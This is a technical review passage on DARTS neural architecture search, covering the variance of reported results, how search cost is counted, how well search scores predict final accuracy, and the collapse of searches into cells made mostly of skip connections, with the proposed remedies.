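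Liu and colleagues also tested whether a cell found on CIFAR-10 would work on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Without searching again, they stacked 14 copies of the CIFAR-10 cells, kept the network below 600 million multiply-add operations per image, and trained it for 250 epochs, which took 12 days on one GPU. The network's top-1 error, the share of images for which its first guess is wrong, was 26.7%. The DARTS cell therefore transferred to a much harder task, but NASNet-A (26.0%) and the best AmoebaNet (24.3%), whose searches used the most computation, did better under the same limit.

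### What the ± covers

The 0.09 in 2.76 ± 0.09% is the standard deviation over ten training runs of one cell. The runs differ in their random starting weights and in small rounding differences, which arise because some GPU routines add numbers in a varying order. About two thirds of single runs should land between 2.67% and 2.85%. The average of the ten runs has a smaller uncertainty of about 0.03 points.

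Liu and colleagues warn on their code page that reporting a single run would be misleading. The trained network they offer for download there has an error of 2.63%, more than one standard deviation better than their average.

The ten runs do not show how much the error would vary if the search were repeated. Li and Talwalkar ran four new DARTS searches and trained each resulting cell once for 600 epochs. The errors were 2.92%, 2.77%, 3.00% and 3.05%, with a mean of 2.94% and a standard deviation of about 0.12 points. Part of that spread comes from random variation in training, since each cell was trained only once. They then trained the best of the four cells with ten seeds and got an error of 2.78 ± 0.12%, close to the published 2.76%. Someone who runs DARTS once and trains the resulting cell should therefore expect an error nearer 2.9% than 2.76%, although four searches give only a rough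 estimate.

The same limit applies to the comparison between the two versions of DARTS. The difference between the second-order cell's 2.76% test error and the first-order cell's 3.00% is more than four times its standard error, so the second-order cell is almost certainly better under this recipe. But the comparison includes only one chosen cell from each version, which is weak evidence that second-order searches generally find better cells. In Microsoft's small-scale reproduction of the experiments by Liu and colleagues, which used one final training run per version, the first-order cell had the lower error, at 2.78% compared with 2.80%.

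Papers differ in what they put after the ±:

| Source | What varies | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 10 training runs of one cell | 97.24 ± 0.09% |
| Subbotko | 5 training runs of one cell | 97.42 ± 0.06% |
| Gandhi and colleagues | 3 searches, with one training run each | 96.95 ± 0.14% |

Gandhi and colleagues train all three cells with the same seed, so their 0.14 measures differences between searches. Subbotko's 0.06 measures random variation in training, so the smaller number does not show that MIDAS is the more dependable search. The averages also differ in meaning, because Gandhi and colleagues average over every cell their searches produced, while the other two rows each describe a cell selected by comparison with others.

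Gandhi and colleagues also measure test accuracy after every epoch and report the highest value. Their average accuracy at the last epoch is 96.84%, which is 0.11 percentage points lower than the average of the highest values. They publish both figures for every cell.

### What the search cost leaves out

The usual figure for second-order DARTS, 4 GPU-days, covers only the four searches. Getting one trained network takes about 6.5 GPU-days, including selection and one final training run. With ten final runs, the total is 20 GPU-days, a fifth of which is search. The nine extra runs are for measuring the method, so someone who just wants a classifier can skip them.

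None of this undermines the comparison with NASNet and AmoebaNet, whose searches took far longer, but it matters much more when comparing fast methods. The original comparison lists ENAS at 0.5 GPU-days, an eighth of the figure for DARTS, but the ENAS figure covers only a single search. When Liu and colleagues ran ENAS themselves and included repeated searches and selection, it took 6 GPU-days in total, compared with 5 for DARTS.

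Later papers do not always count search time in the same way. Subbotko lists second-order DARTS at 1 GPU-day, which is the time for one of the four searches behind the 2.76% result. Gandhi and colleagues report a search time of about 43.5 minutes, which they say excludes the final training of each cell. That training takes between 6.5 and 8 hours on the same type of GPU, so an even faster search would hardly change how long it takes to get a finished network.

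Yang and colleagues found no report of the time spent tuning settings such as learning rates for any of the methods they examined. Li and Talwalkar note that Liu and colleagues tuned the training settings of their final architectures without documenting how. Li and Talwalkar also could not reproduce the original searches exactly, because Liu and colleagues released their code without the random seeds and the CIFAR-10 code gave different results each time it ran.

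### The recurrent cell

Liu and colleagues also applied DARTS to predicting the next word in Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The network is recurrent, meaning it reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier words. DARTS designs the cell that updates this summary. The candidate operations are simple functions applied to each number, such as the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each node keeps one incoming edge instead of two.

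The score is perplexity, for which lower is better. Second-order DARTS has a test perplexity of 55.7, which means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 55.7 equally likely words. The first-order version has 57.6, and the best of eight random cells has 59.4. A hand-designed network with a more elaborate output layer is better than all of them, at 54.4.

As on CIFAR-10, the search uses a smaller network than the final evaluation, with a summary of 300 numbers instead of 850. Four searches take one GPU-day, and choosing among the resulting cells, by training each for 300 epochs, takes another. Unlike on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues then trained the chosen cell once, for much longer, instead of repeatedly, so the 55.7 has no ±.

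The seed matters more for recurrent cells. After the 300 epochs, the cells from the four original searches had validation perplexities of 67.3, 66.3, 63.4 and 63.4. Li and Talwalkar ran four more searches and got 64.5, 67.7, 64.0 and 67.7, and their best cell later reached a test perplexity of 55.9. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and consider selection particularly important for recurrent cells, but less so for image classifiers, whose performance they found did not depend strongly on the starting point.

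## How well do search scores predict final test accuracy?

Search scores can be too low or too high as estimates of final test accuracy, and they can also rank architectures in the wrong order. Only the order affects which architecture a search returns. If the scores were nine points too low for every architecture, the search would still pick the best one.

### Why accuracy is lower during the search

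In *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) found that a trained DARTS supernet classified 88.44% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The published DARTS network reaches 97.24%, so the supernet makes about four times as many mistakes.

The final network is larger than the search network, trains for twelve times as many epochs on twice as many images, and benefits from cutout and the other techniques added for final training.

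These causes are hard to separate, but training time seems to matter most. Li and Talwalkar trained four DARTS cells at full size, and the networks averaged 92.2% accuracy after 100 epochs and 97.1% after 600. The extra epochs would therefore explain about five of the nine points. Depth also matters, since Yang and colleagues found that changing the number of cells in a network affects its accuracy much more than changing the cell's design.

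### Supernet validation accuracy

A DARTS search produces one supernet and one architecture, so the supernet's accuracy cannot rank architectures within a search, but it could help to choose between searches. *Is Differentiable Architecture Search truly a One-Shot Method?* (2021) tests this on two tasks, restoring blurred signals and restoring downsampled ones, by comparing each supernet's validation score with its architecture's score after retraining. A better supernet did not always give a better architecture. On the downsampling task, the two scores were only weakly correlated, and the best architecture came from a search whose supernet had an average score.

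In *NAS-Bench-1Shot1*, Zela, Siems and Hutter (2020) tracked the same relationship throughout each search. At every epoch, they identified the architecture the search would return if it stopped there and looked up its test error in NAS-Bench-101. In 50-epoch DARTS searches, this error fell along with the supernet's validation error. In searches with PC-DARTS, a variant that sends only some of the channels through the candidate operations, the supernet improved smoothly while the selected architectures got slightly worse at first. In 200-epoch DARTS searches, the selected architectures eventually got worse.

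Zela, Siems and Hutter tuned search settings such as the learning rate to improve the selected architecture's validation accuracy, which they looked up in a table of trained architectures. They did not trust the supernet's score as a target. The best settings brought the selected architectures up to ten times closer to the best in the search space than the default DARTS settings did. Without such a table, this tuning would require a full training run for every setting tried.

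### Shared-weight accuracy

Shared-weight accuracy gives each architecture its own score, but the score also depends on the weights the architecture inherits. *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search* (Dhanush M and Joseph, 2026) describes one way that architectures sharing weights can interfere with each other. A convolution may receive its input from different places in different architectures, and an update that suits one input can make the same filter worse for another.

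In an early study, Bender and colleagues reported a strong correlation on CIFAR-10 between accuracy with shared weights and accuracy after separate training. However, they retrained only a small sample of architectures. They also trained the supernet differently from DARTS, switching off more and more of its paths at random so that its operations learned to work without each other.

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used search spaces small enough for them to know the true ranking. One contained 32 recurrent cells for predicting text. They trained each cell separately ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours, and ranked the cells by average performance. Then they trained a single set of shared weights for all 32, giving each batch of text to a randomly chosen cell, and ranked the cells again. They repeated the shared training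 with ten random seeds. Kendall's tau between the two rankings ranged from −0.116 to 0.282 and averaged −0.004, which means there was almost no agreement. In a typical run, the cell ranked first after shared training was sixth in the true ranking.

The experiments on image classifiers each compared up to 200 cells from NAS-Bench-101. They tested two ways of training the shared weights. One picks an architecture at random for each batch, and the other, FairNAS, gives every candidate operation the same number of updates.

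| Nodes per cell | Architectures in the space | Tau with random picks | Tau with FairNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91 | 0.441 | −0.043 |
| 5 | about 2,500 | 0.314 | −0.028 |
| 6 | about 64,000 | 0.214 | −0.221 |
| 7 | about 423,000 | 0.195 | −0.232 |

A tau of 0.195 means that the shared weights put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline in larger spaces to more weight sharing. They tested this on 12 architectures that differed only in the last node of a cell. Tau was 0.67 for those that shared no weight matrices with the earlier nodes, 0.33 with one shared matrix, −0.33 with two and 0 with three. Each value is based on only three architectures, so the trend is suggestive at best.

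The FairNAS results also show that tau is a poor predictor of a single pick's accuracy. In the six-node space, FairNAS had a tau of −0.221, but one of its ten picks reached 94.47% accuracy, the highest of any cell found by a weight-sharing method in these experiments. The ten picks averaged 91.75%.

Removing weight sharing gives better evidence that it harms the search. Yu and colleagues replaced the shared-weight scores in two search methods, ENAS and NAO (which trains a model to predict accuracy from a numerical description of the architecture), with accuracies from the NAS-Bench-101 table. Over ten searches of the seven-node space, the average accuracy of the selected cells rose from 91.83% to 93.54% for ENAS and from 92.59% to 93.08% for NAO. The search strategies had not changed, so the poor shared-weight scores had been leading them to worse cells.

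DARTS is missing from these rankings because it never evaluates individual architectures during the search, so Yu and colleagues looked at the ones it selects. In ten searches among the 32 recurrent cells, DARTS never found one of the five best, though ten random picks would also miss all five about 18% of the time. In the full DARTS space, the cells from ten searches averaged 96.62 ± 0.23% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.48 ± 0.18% for ten random cells.

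### Shared weights in a DARTS supernet

Zela, Siems and Hutter used weights from a DARTS supernet to score discrete architectures in three subsets of NAS-Bench-101. In each subset, they scored every architecture whose nodes all contribute to the output. The largest subset had 137,406 of these. They repeated the scoring at every tenth epoch of the search and compared the scores with the accuracies in the NAS-Bench-101 table. Spearman's correlation, which measures agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, stayed between −0.25 and 0.3 for DARTS, PC-DARTS and two other methods.

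The supernet starts with 16 channels and the networks in the table with 128, so some of the disagreement may come from size rather than shared weights. To examine size alone, the researchers trained 150 architectures separately in small networks, with no shared weights, and compared their ranking with the table's. With nine cells, as in the full networks, the correlation rose as they added channels up to 16, then fell. With three cells, the correlation was highest with two channels. So making the small network more like the large one doesn't always improve the ranking.

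A DARTS supernet has a further difficulty. Its weights have only ever worked as parts of a blend. *Landmark Regularization* describes an attempt to score single architectures in a supernet of this kind, using PC-DARTS on NAS-Bench-201. When the researchers gave one operation per edge a share of 1 and the others 0, accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. They then left all the operations running and raised the share of the chosen one by only 0.01. This gave accuracies of 50–60% and a usable, though poor, ranking with a tau of 0.12. (They used a "sparse" version of tau, which treats architectures with almost equal accuracies as tied.)

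Adding a penalty to the supernet's training raised this tau to 0.269. The penalty compares pairs of architectures whose true order is known, and applies whenever the supernet gives the worse one a lower loss. The best architecture found with the penalty ranked 245th, compared with 906th without it. The method needs some separately trained architectures to begin with, which uses up part of the compute that weight sharing saves.

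Supernets that train one architecture at a time do much better on the same benchmark. Without the penalty, three such methods had sparse taus of 0.49 to 0.57 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, and 0.62 to 0.64 on a reduced version of ImageNet. These are far above the 0.195 that Yu and colleagues found in the seven-node space. Ignoring near-ties explains some of the difference, and the smaller space probably explains more. *Single Path One-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Uniform Sampling* (2019) supports the second explanation, since its tests on NAS-Bench-201 showed higher correlations when the space left out some of the five operations.

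How well shared weights rank architectures depends on the search space and the training method. Published rank correlations range from slightly negative to above 0.6, and supernets trained as blends of operations, as in DARTS, are near the bottom of that range.

### Short retraining

Training each architecture separately for a short time avoids the problems of shared weights. DARTS relies on such a score to choose among its four cells. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the procedure, they recorded the test error of all four cells at 100 and at 600 epochs:

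| Cell | Error at 100 epochs | Rank | Error at 600 epochs | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.63% | 2 | 2.92% | 2 |
| 2 | 7.67% | 3 | 2.77% | 1 |
| 3 | 8.38% | 4 | 3.00% | 3 |
| 4 | 7.51% | 1 | 3.05% | 4 |

Of the four cells, the one that ranked first after 100 epochs ranked last after the full 600. Only two of the six pairs of cells kept their order, for a Kendall's tau of −0.33. Choosing at 100 epochs would have given a final error of 3.05% instead of 2.77%. Li and Talwalkar therefore trained all four cells for 600 epochs before choosing, which raised the compute used for selection from one GPU-day to six.

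Four cells with one training run each are too few to show how often such reversals happen. A single cell's error varies between training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.12 points, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.17. The final gap of 0.28 between cells 2 and 4 is larger than that, but not by enough to rule out chance.

Another reason for caution is that the 100-epoch errors seem to come from partway through the 600-epoch runs, since Li and Talwalkar call them "intermediate". The DARTS recipe lowers the learning rate gradually to zero, so after 100 of the 600 epochs it is still close to its starting value. A run planned to last 100 epochs would finish with a low learning rate and might rank the cells differently.

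Yang and colleagues had much more data, from 214 random architectures in the DARTS space that they trained for 600 epochs. The correlation between accuracy at a given epoch and final accuracy grew slowly and almost linearly. The ranking did not settle early, so any cut in training time makes it somewhat less reliable. Averaging accuracy over several neighbouring epochs gave a stronger correlation, and it takes little extra computation for anyone who has to stop early.

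The ranking of recurrent cells can also change during training. Li and Talwalkar compared the best cells from four search methods on Penn Treebank. After 300 epochs, the cells' validation perplexities were between 63.8 and 64.0, and the DARTS cell was last. After 3,600 epochs, the DARTS cell was second with a test perplexity of 55.9, and the others had 55.5, 56.4 and 56.5. The early scores were almost tied, so they were little help in predicting the final order, although the eventual winner led throughout.

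### Errors along the chain

A search may use one score to predict another, which in turn predicts final accuracy. *BINAS* (2021) gives a formula for how far the correlations carry over. If $a$ is the correlation between the first score and the second, and $b$ is the correlation between the second score and final accuracy, then the correlation $c$ between the first score and final accuracy satisfies

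$$|c - ab| \le \sqrt{(1 - a^2)(1 - b^2)}$$

The formula holds for both Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau. BINAS reports values of 0.99 and 0.97, which guarantee an overall correlation of at least about 0.93. Two correlations of 0.9 guarantee only 0.62, and with two of 0.7 the overall correlation could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. Even if each step works fairly well, the first score may therefore be a poor predictor of final accuracy, so the two have to be compared directly.

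### The depth gap

The best cell for the 8-cell supernet may not be the best for the 20-cell final network. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random architectures at both depths and found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.54 between the two rankings. Some architectures shifted by up to 18 places.

They conclude that the depth gap is real, but their own results cast doubt on this. When they trained 32 architectures twice at the same depth, changing only the random seed, tau between the two sets of results was 0.48. Changing the depth disturbed the ranking no more than changing the seed did. With 32 architectures, tau is uncertain by roughly 0.1, so the two values are indistinguishable. Depth may still have its own effect, but this experiment doesn't show one.

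In *Progressive Differentiable Architecture Search*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019) argue that a short search with a supernet favours shallow networks because they learn faster at first, even though deeper ones tend to be more accurate in the end. When they ran DARTS several times, its normal cells tended to have shallow connections, with few operations in a row.

P-DARTS deepens the supernet in three stages, from 5 cells to 11 and then 17. A deeper supernet needs more memory, so the method drops the operations with the smallest shares, cutting the candidates on each edge from eight in the first stage to five in the second and three in the third. It resets the network weights at each stage because keeping the old ones steered the search towards architectures suited to a shallow network.

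P-DARTS found a cell with a test error of 2.50%, compared with 2.76% for DARTS, and took 0.3 GPU-days. Its deeper supernets favoured skip connections even more strongly, so Chen and colleagues also randomly blocked these connections during the search and fixed their number in the final cell. They report that final accuracy depended heavily on this number, so the lower error could be due as much to the limit on skip connections as to the deeper search.

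*Cyclic Differentiable Architecture Search* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2020) brings the final network into the search. Its method, CDARTS, trains a shallow supernet and a deep network side by side. At regular intervals, it builds the deep network from the operations with the largest current shares. The supernet then learns to match both the deep network's outputs and the correct labels, so the deep network influences the architecture parameters. Over five searches on CIFAR-10, CDARTS cells averaged 97.52% test accuracy after retraining. In the same comparison, first-order DARTS averaged 96.93% and second-order DARTS averaged 96.85%.

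The researchers also tested the feedback separately on ImageNet. With a penalty to limit skip connections but no feedback, the selected network reached 72.8% accuracy. Adding the feedback raised this to 75.7%, and training the deep network's weights at the same time raised it to 76.6%. This is better evidence than the P-DARTS results because the penalty was present in all three cases. The experiment shows that information from the final network helps, but not that depth is the reason.

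CDARTS also ranked architectures better. Yu, Peng and colleagues sampled cells, ranked them by their architecture parameters, and found a Kendall's tau of 0.49 with retrained accuracy. They compare this with 0.19 for a supernet trained on one random architecture at a time, but they took that figure from other work, so the conditions may not match. They add that CDARTS still cannot reliably rank architectures with similar accuracies.

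### The limit set by random seeds

The tau of 0.48 between seeds affects how to read every other correlation in the DARTS space. Yang and colleagues fully trained the same architectures under two seeds, with no shared weights and no change in size, but about one pair in four swapped rank. An architecture's accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average between seeds, and by 0.39 at most. Many architectures in this space differ in accuracy by less than that. A search score that disagrees with a single final training run may therefore be right about the architecture.

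A perfect score could do somewhat better than 0.48, because that figure compares two noisy rankings and a perfect score would have no noise of its own. Its limit can be estimated by assuming that accuracies and noise both follow bell curves. The correlation between the two sets of accuracies is then

$$r = \sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2} \times 0.48\right) \approx 0.68$$

A noise-free score would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.68} \approx 0.83$ with the accuracy from a single training run, or a tau of about 0.62. This is a rough ceiling for predicting the result of one run in the DARTS space. Training each architecture ten times and averaging the results would raise the ceiling to a tau of about 0.87.

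Noise in the final score does not explain the poor results for shared weights in other spaces. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues averaged ten training runs for each of their 32 recurrent cells and still found no agreement between search and final scores. NAS-Bench-101 averages accuracy over three runs, and the standard deviation across its seven-node space is 5.84 points, many times larger than the effect of a seed, so the tau of 0.195 there reflects a failure to rank the architectures.

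### When a weak correlation is enough

A weak score can still help remove bad candidates. Suppose a score has a tau of 1/3 with final accuracy, so it orders two in three pairs of architectures correctly. If scores and accuracies follow bell curves, the top-scoring 10% of architectures will average about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean accuracy. That is a useful gain for a score that takes seconds to calculate, at least in a space where architectures differ widely in accuracy. In the DARTS space, where the standard deviation is only 0.23 percentage points, the gain is about 0.2 points.

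The same score is much worse at ranking the architectures it has shortlisted. Within that top tenth, tau drops to about 0.15, meaning only 57% of pairs are in the right order. The shortlisted architectures have similar scores, so errors in the scores matter more.

*Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) reports this pattern for networks that label every pixel of an image. Spearman's correlation between rankings after short and longer training was 0.904 among 20 random architectures and 0.734 among 20 picked by a trained controller. The difference is in the expected direction, but with 20 architectures in each group it could be due to chance.

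In the NAS-Bench-201 tests of single-path training, searching with shared weights also could find architectures near the best but could not guarantee finding the best one. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports that shared-weight rankings loosely followed the true ranking and varied a lot between runs. The architecture that came first in a shared-weight ranking was typically 15th to 19th in the true ranking. Retraining the top three instead of the top one gave slightly better results but required more training.

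The four cells from a DARTS run are hard to rank because all four are already the product of a search. In Li and Talwalkar's experiment, their final accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other. A score that could easily reject a network with 90% accuracy may be useless for choosing among such similar cells.

Recent work still has this problem. Dhanush M and Joseph tried to reduce the interference between architectures by giving each shared convolution a small correction for each possible source of its input. They began with 2,000 random architectures, added others during the search, and ranked them all using the shared weights. They describe this score as a way to compare candidates, "not a forecast" of the final network's accuracy. When they trained the top five separately for 50 epochs, the order changed. The order also changed in a second experiment, on image segmentation. They therefore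 chose the final image classifier using the 50-epoch scores, though scores after 100 epochs had misranked Li and Talwalkar's four cells.

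## Why can validation loss improve while the chosen network gets worse?

A DARTS search can keep lowering its validation loss while the architecture it would return gets worse. Zela and colleagues showed this in a search space of 81 architectures, all of which they had trained in advance. Each of the two cell types has one intermediate node with two incoming edges, and each edge can be a 3×3 separable convolution, a skip connection or max pooling, which gives 3<sup>4</sup> combinations. DARTS came close to the best of the 81, but from around epoch 40 the architecture it selected got worse, even though the supernet's validation error did not rise.

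The validation loss is computed on the blend, which can improve through combinations of operations that discretisation then breaks up. In the worst cases, known as collapse, the final cell consists almost entirely of skip connections, which have no weights to train.

Longer searches make DARTS more likely to choose a cell with too many skip connections. In four searches on CIFAR-10, Chu and colleagues saw skip connections accumulate after about 20 epochs. In one of those searches, skip connections took five of the cell's eight places. Subbotko ran DARTS for 100 epochs instead of 50 and also got a cell with many skip connections. At the standard 50 epochs, the problem is fairly mild in the original search space, which Liu and colleagues used to develop the method.

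### Four spaces in which DARTS fails

Zela and colleagues built four reduced search spaces, S1 to S4, and ran DARTS on them with its original settings. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. The "selected cell" is the best of the cells found in four searches, judged by a short retraining. The last column gives the number of operations without weights in the normal cells, as counted by Chen and Hsieh (2020) in *Stabilizing Differentiable Architecture Search via Perturbation-based Regularization*.

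| Space | Candidates on each edge | Test error of selected cell | Mean of three searches | Operations without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Two operations, which differ between edges | 3.84% | 4.66 ± 0.71% | 8 of 8 |
| S2 | 3×3 separable convolution, skip connection | 4.85% | 4.42 ± 0.40% | 7 of 8 |
| S3 | The same two, plus zero | 3.34% | 4.12 ± 0.85% | 8 of 8 |
| S4 | 3×3 separable convolution, noise | 7.20% | 6.95 ± 0.18% | 5 of 8 |

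Zela and colleagues made S1 by repeatedly dropping the least important operations from the full DARTS space until two remained on each edge. S1, S2 and S3 are subsets of the full space, so they should be easier to search. They also contain good architectures, since other methods have found cells in each with errors below 2.8%.

The noise operation in S4 replaces its input with random numbers. Zela and colleagues added it because a good search should never choose it, but DARTS chose it for five of the eight operations. S4 has no skip connections, so an explanation based only on skip connections cannot cover every failure.

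### The result on NAS-Bench-201

DARTS does far worse on NAS-Bench-201, where each connection can be a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection or zero. *DARTS-* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists a CIFAR-10 test accuracy of 54.30% for DARTS, while the best architecture in the table reaches 94.37%. The standard deviation between DARTS searches is 0.00, which suggests that every search ended at the same or an equivalent architecture.

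*DARTS without a Validation Set* (Fil, Ru and colleagues, 2021) notes that the selected architecture often contains only skip connections. It reports a higher accuracy for DARTS, 65.38 ± 7.84%, apparently from a later version of the benchmark, but this is still nearly 30 points below the best accuracy.

Retraining would reveal this failure, since the architecture behind the 54.30% reaches only 39.77% validation accuracy when trained on its own. The supernet's validation loss doesn't show it because the convolutions are still running in the blend.

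### Sharply curved regions of the loss

Zela and colleagues trace the failures to the shape of the validation loss around the final α values. Rounding the blend to a single architecture changes the loss little if the loss is flat there, but can raise it a lot if the loss curves sharply upwards.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss with respect to α, measures how sharply the loss curves as α changes. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue, called the dominant eigenvalue $\lambda_{max}$, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction.

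Chen and Hsieh show how it limits the cost of rounding. At a minimum the slope is zero, so only the curvature matters for a small move. If $d$ is the change from the blend to the discrete architecture, then

$$\text{rise in validation loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} d^\top H d \le \tfrac{1}{2} \lambda_{max} \lVert d \rVert^2$$

Suppose an edge has two operations with shares of 0.6 and 0.4. Rounding them to 1 and 0 moves each by 0.4, so $\lVert d \rVert^2$ is 0.32. If the curvature with respect to the shares is 0.5, the loss rises by at most 0.08. If the curvature is 5, the loss could rise by 0.8, which would more than halve the probability the network typically gives the correct class.

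Zela and colleagues found a correlation of 0.867 between the dominant eigenvalue and final test error across 24 architectures from S1. Some came from standard DARTS and others from versions with stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits its training data. Regularisation may lower both curvature and test error without one causing the other.

Their remedy is to stop the search when curvature rises too fast. They average the dominant eigenvalue over five epochs to get $\bar{\lambda}(i)$ at epoch $i$, and stop if

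$$\frac{\bar{\lambda}(i-5)}{\bar{\lambda}(i)} < 0.75$$

The search then returns the architecture from epoch $i-5$. The rule allows curvature to grow by up to a third in five epochs. A rise from 0.30 to 0.42 in that time would give a ratio of 0.71 and end the search.

Over three searches in each space, early stopping cut the mean error from 4.66% to 3.05% in S1, from 4.42% to 3.41% in S2 and from 6.95% to 4.17% in S4. In S3 it fell only from 4.12% to 3.71%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. These gains show that the later epochs make the chosen network worse, but they don't show that curvature is the cause. Skip connections also accumulate over time, so a rule that counted them would also stop the search early. Chu and colleagues describe *DARTS+* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) as limiting each cell to two skip connections, and say this amounts to early stopping.

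The curvature argument is also incomplete, because its formula describes the loss after rounding with the supernet's weights unchanged, whereas DARTS discards those weights and trains the final network from scratch. Chen and Hsieh acknowledge that the bound may be loose for this reason. Although low curvature limits the damage from rounding, a network chosen where curvature is high may still perform well after retraining.

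### Smoothing the loss

If sharp curvature is the problem, a search that avoids it should do better. Chen and Hsieh's SmoothDARTS trains the network weights to work for a range of blends around the current one. It shifts the operations' shares before each weight update, and the range of these shifts grows from 0.03 to 0.3 over the search.

One version makes random shifts $\delta$, drawn evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Since the shifts average zero, the slope of the loss cancels out and the curvature remains:

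$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(w, \alpha + \delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(w, \alpha) + \frac{\epsilon^2}{6} \operatorname{Tr}(H)$$

Here α stands for the shares, and $\operatorname{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues. Minimising the average loss over the shifts therefore also penalises curvature. The other version looks for the shift that raises the training loss most. In the paper's tests, this increased the search time from 8 to 16 hours. It found cells with errors of 2.73%, 2.65%, 2.49% and 2.87% in S1 to S4. Both versions kept curvature low.

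Chen and Hsieh also tried penalising curvature directly. This should be the clearest test of the explanation, but it helped less than either version of SmoothDARTS. They suggest this is because their estimate of the curvature could sample only a few of the many possible directions. Shifting the shares may also help for another reason, such as making the weights less specialised to one blend.

Other results separate curvature from performance more clearly:

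- In S3, Chu, Wang and colleagues compared a DARTS search with a search using their own method. The dominant eigenvalues were similar, at 0.52 and 0.42, but the final accuracies were 94.84% and 97.58%.
- On the NAS-Bench-101 subsets, Chen and Hsieh found that curvature in PC-DARTS rose much as it did in DARTS, yet PC-DARTS was the best of the existing methods on two of the three subsets.
- On the largest of those subsets, Fil and colleagues found that curvature and accuracy rose together in DARTS. With a different search objective, they fell together.

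Curvature is therefore an unreliable warning sign, and an early-stopping rule based on it could reject good architectures. A weaker form of the explanation is still plausible. Chu, Wang and colleagues also plotted validation accuracy at larger distances from the final α values, and it fell more gently for their method than for DARTS. Rounding moves α a long way, so the curvature at the final α values may be a poor predictor of the loss after rounding.

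### An advantage for skip connections

Curvature does not explain why skip connections in particular come to dominate. Chu and colleagues attribute this to how they work with convolutions. An edge in the supernet adds a share of its input to a share of the convolution's output, much like a block of ResNet, a hand-designed network whose skip connections make deep networks easier to train. A larger skip share therefore helps the supernet, but it reduces the shares of the other operations because the softmax makes all the shares sum to one. Discretisation then keeps the skip connection and deletes the convolution that made it useful.

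Fair DARTS calls this an unfair advantage, meaning that it helps an operation win the competition more than it helps the final network. The method removes the competition by replacing the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each operation, so one share can grow without shrinking the rest. An extra loss term pushes each share towards 0 or 1. Cells from seven searches averaged 97.46% test accuracy.

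That result is harder to interpret because Fair DARTS also changes which architectures the search can return. In a search on ImageNet, for example, Fair DARTS could keep both a skip connection and a convolution block in the same layer, while DARTS had to choose one and picked the skip connection in 11 of 19 layers.

Chu and colleagues also tested the advantage with the softmax left in place. When they removed skip connections from the candidates, no other operation came to dominate. The resulting cells averaged 96.88 ± 0.18% accuracy, compared with 96.76 ± 0.32% for standard DARTS, a difference well within the variation expected from seven searches. When they added random noise to the skip connections' architecture parameters, the average over four searches was 97.12 ± 0.23%. But seven random cells limited to two skip connections averaged 97.01 ± 0.24% without any search, so the noise may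 have helped just by keeping the number of skip connections down.

*Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022) reports a similar test with longer searches. Over five runs, DARTS without skip connections performed consistently as the number of epochs grew, and its results varied less than those of standard DARTS. This is good evidence that skip connections cause the instability in that search space, but it doesn't show how they cause it.

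DARTS-, the method of Chu, Wang and colleagues, tests a more specific mechanism. They argue that skip connections do two jobs in a supernet: they are candidates for the final network, and they carry gradients back to the early layers, which speeds up training. DARTS- gives the second job to an extra skip connection on every edge, which is not a candidate:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \beta x + \sum_k p_k \, o_k(x)$$

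The strength of the extra connection, β, starts at 1 and falls to 0 by the end of the search. At the start, a candidate skip connection has a share of only about 0.15, so it adds little to a gradient path that already exists. If the explanation is right, a weaker extra connection should work less well, and the researchers tested this in S3 with three searches per setting:

| Starting value of β | Test error |
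|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 ± 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 2.76 ± 0.16% |
| 0.4 | 3.04 ± 0.19% |
| 0.1 | 3.11 ± 0.16% |
| 0 (standard DARTS) | 4.58 ± 1.3% |

The steady improvement is better evidence than a single comparison with DARTS. In another test, the extra connection was a 1×1 convolution that initially passed its input on unchanged. It worked about as well, averaging 97.25% accuracy in S3, as expected if the gradient path is what matters.

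However, DARTS- also works in S4, where its best cell had an error of 2.86%, compared with 7.20% for DARTS. S4 has no candidate skip connection, so the method can't be helping there by removing the skip connection's advantage. The extra path must help in some other way, perhaps by improving the training of the convolutions, and this may explain part of the gain in the other spaces too.

### Convolutions that overfit

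*Operation-Level Early Stopping for Robustifying Differentiable NAS* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) attributes the problem to overfitting. DARTS trains the convolutions on one half of the data and updates α on the other. As the search goes on, the convolutions overfit the training half and become less useful on the validation half. Skip connections have no weights, so they cannot overfit. Gradient descent on α then correctly shifts the blend away from the deteriorated convolutions, although the same convolutions would do well in a network trained from scratch. DARTS+ gave an earlier version of this explanation in 2019.

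Zela and colleagues also use the term overfitting, but they mean that the architecture parameters, α, overfit the validation half. This seems less likely to be the main problem in the original DARTS search space, because the search fits only 224 of these parameters to 25,000 images, and a DARTS supernet is about as accurate on the test images as on the validation half.

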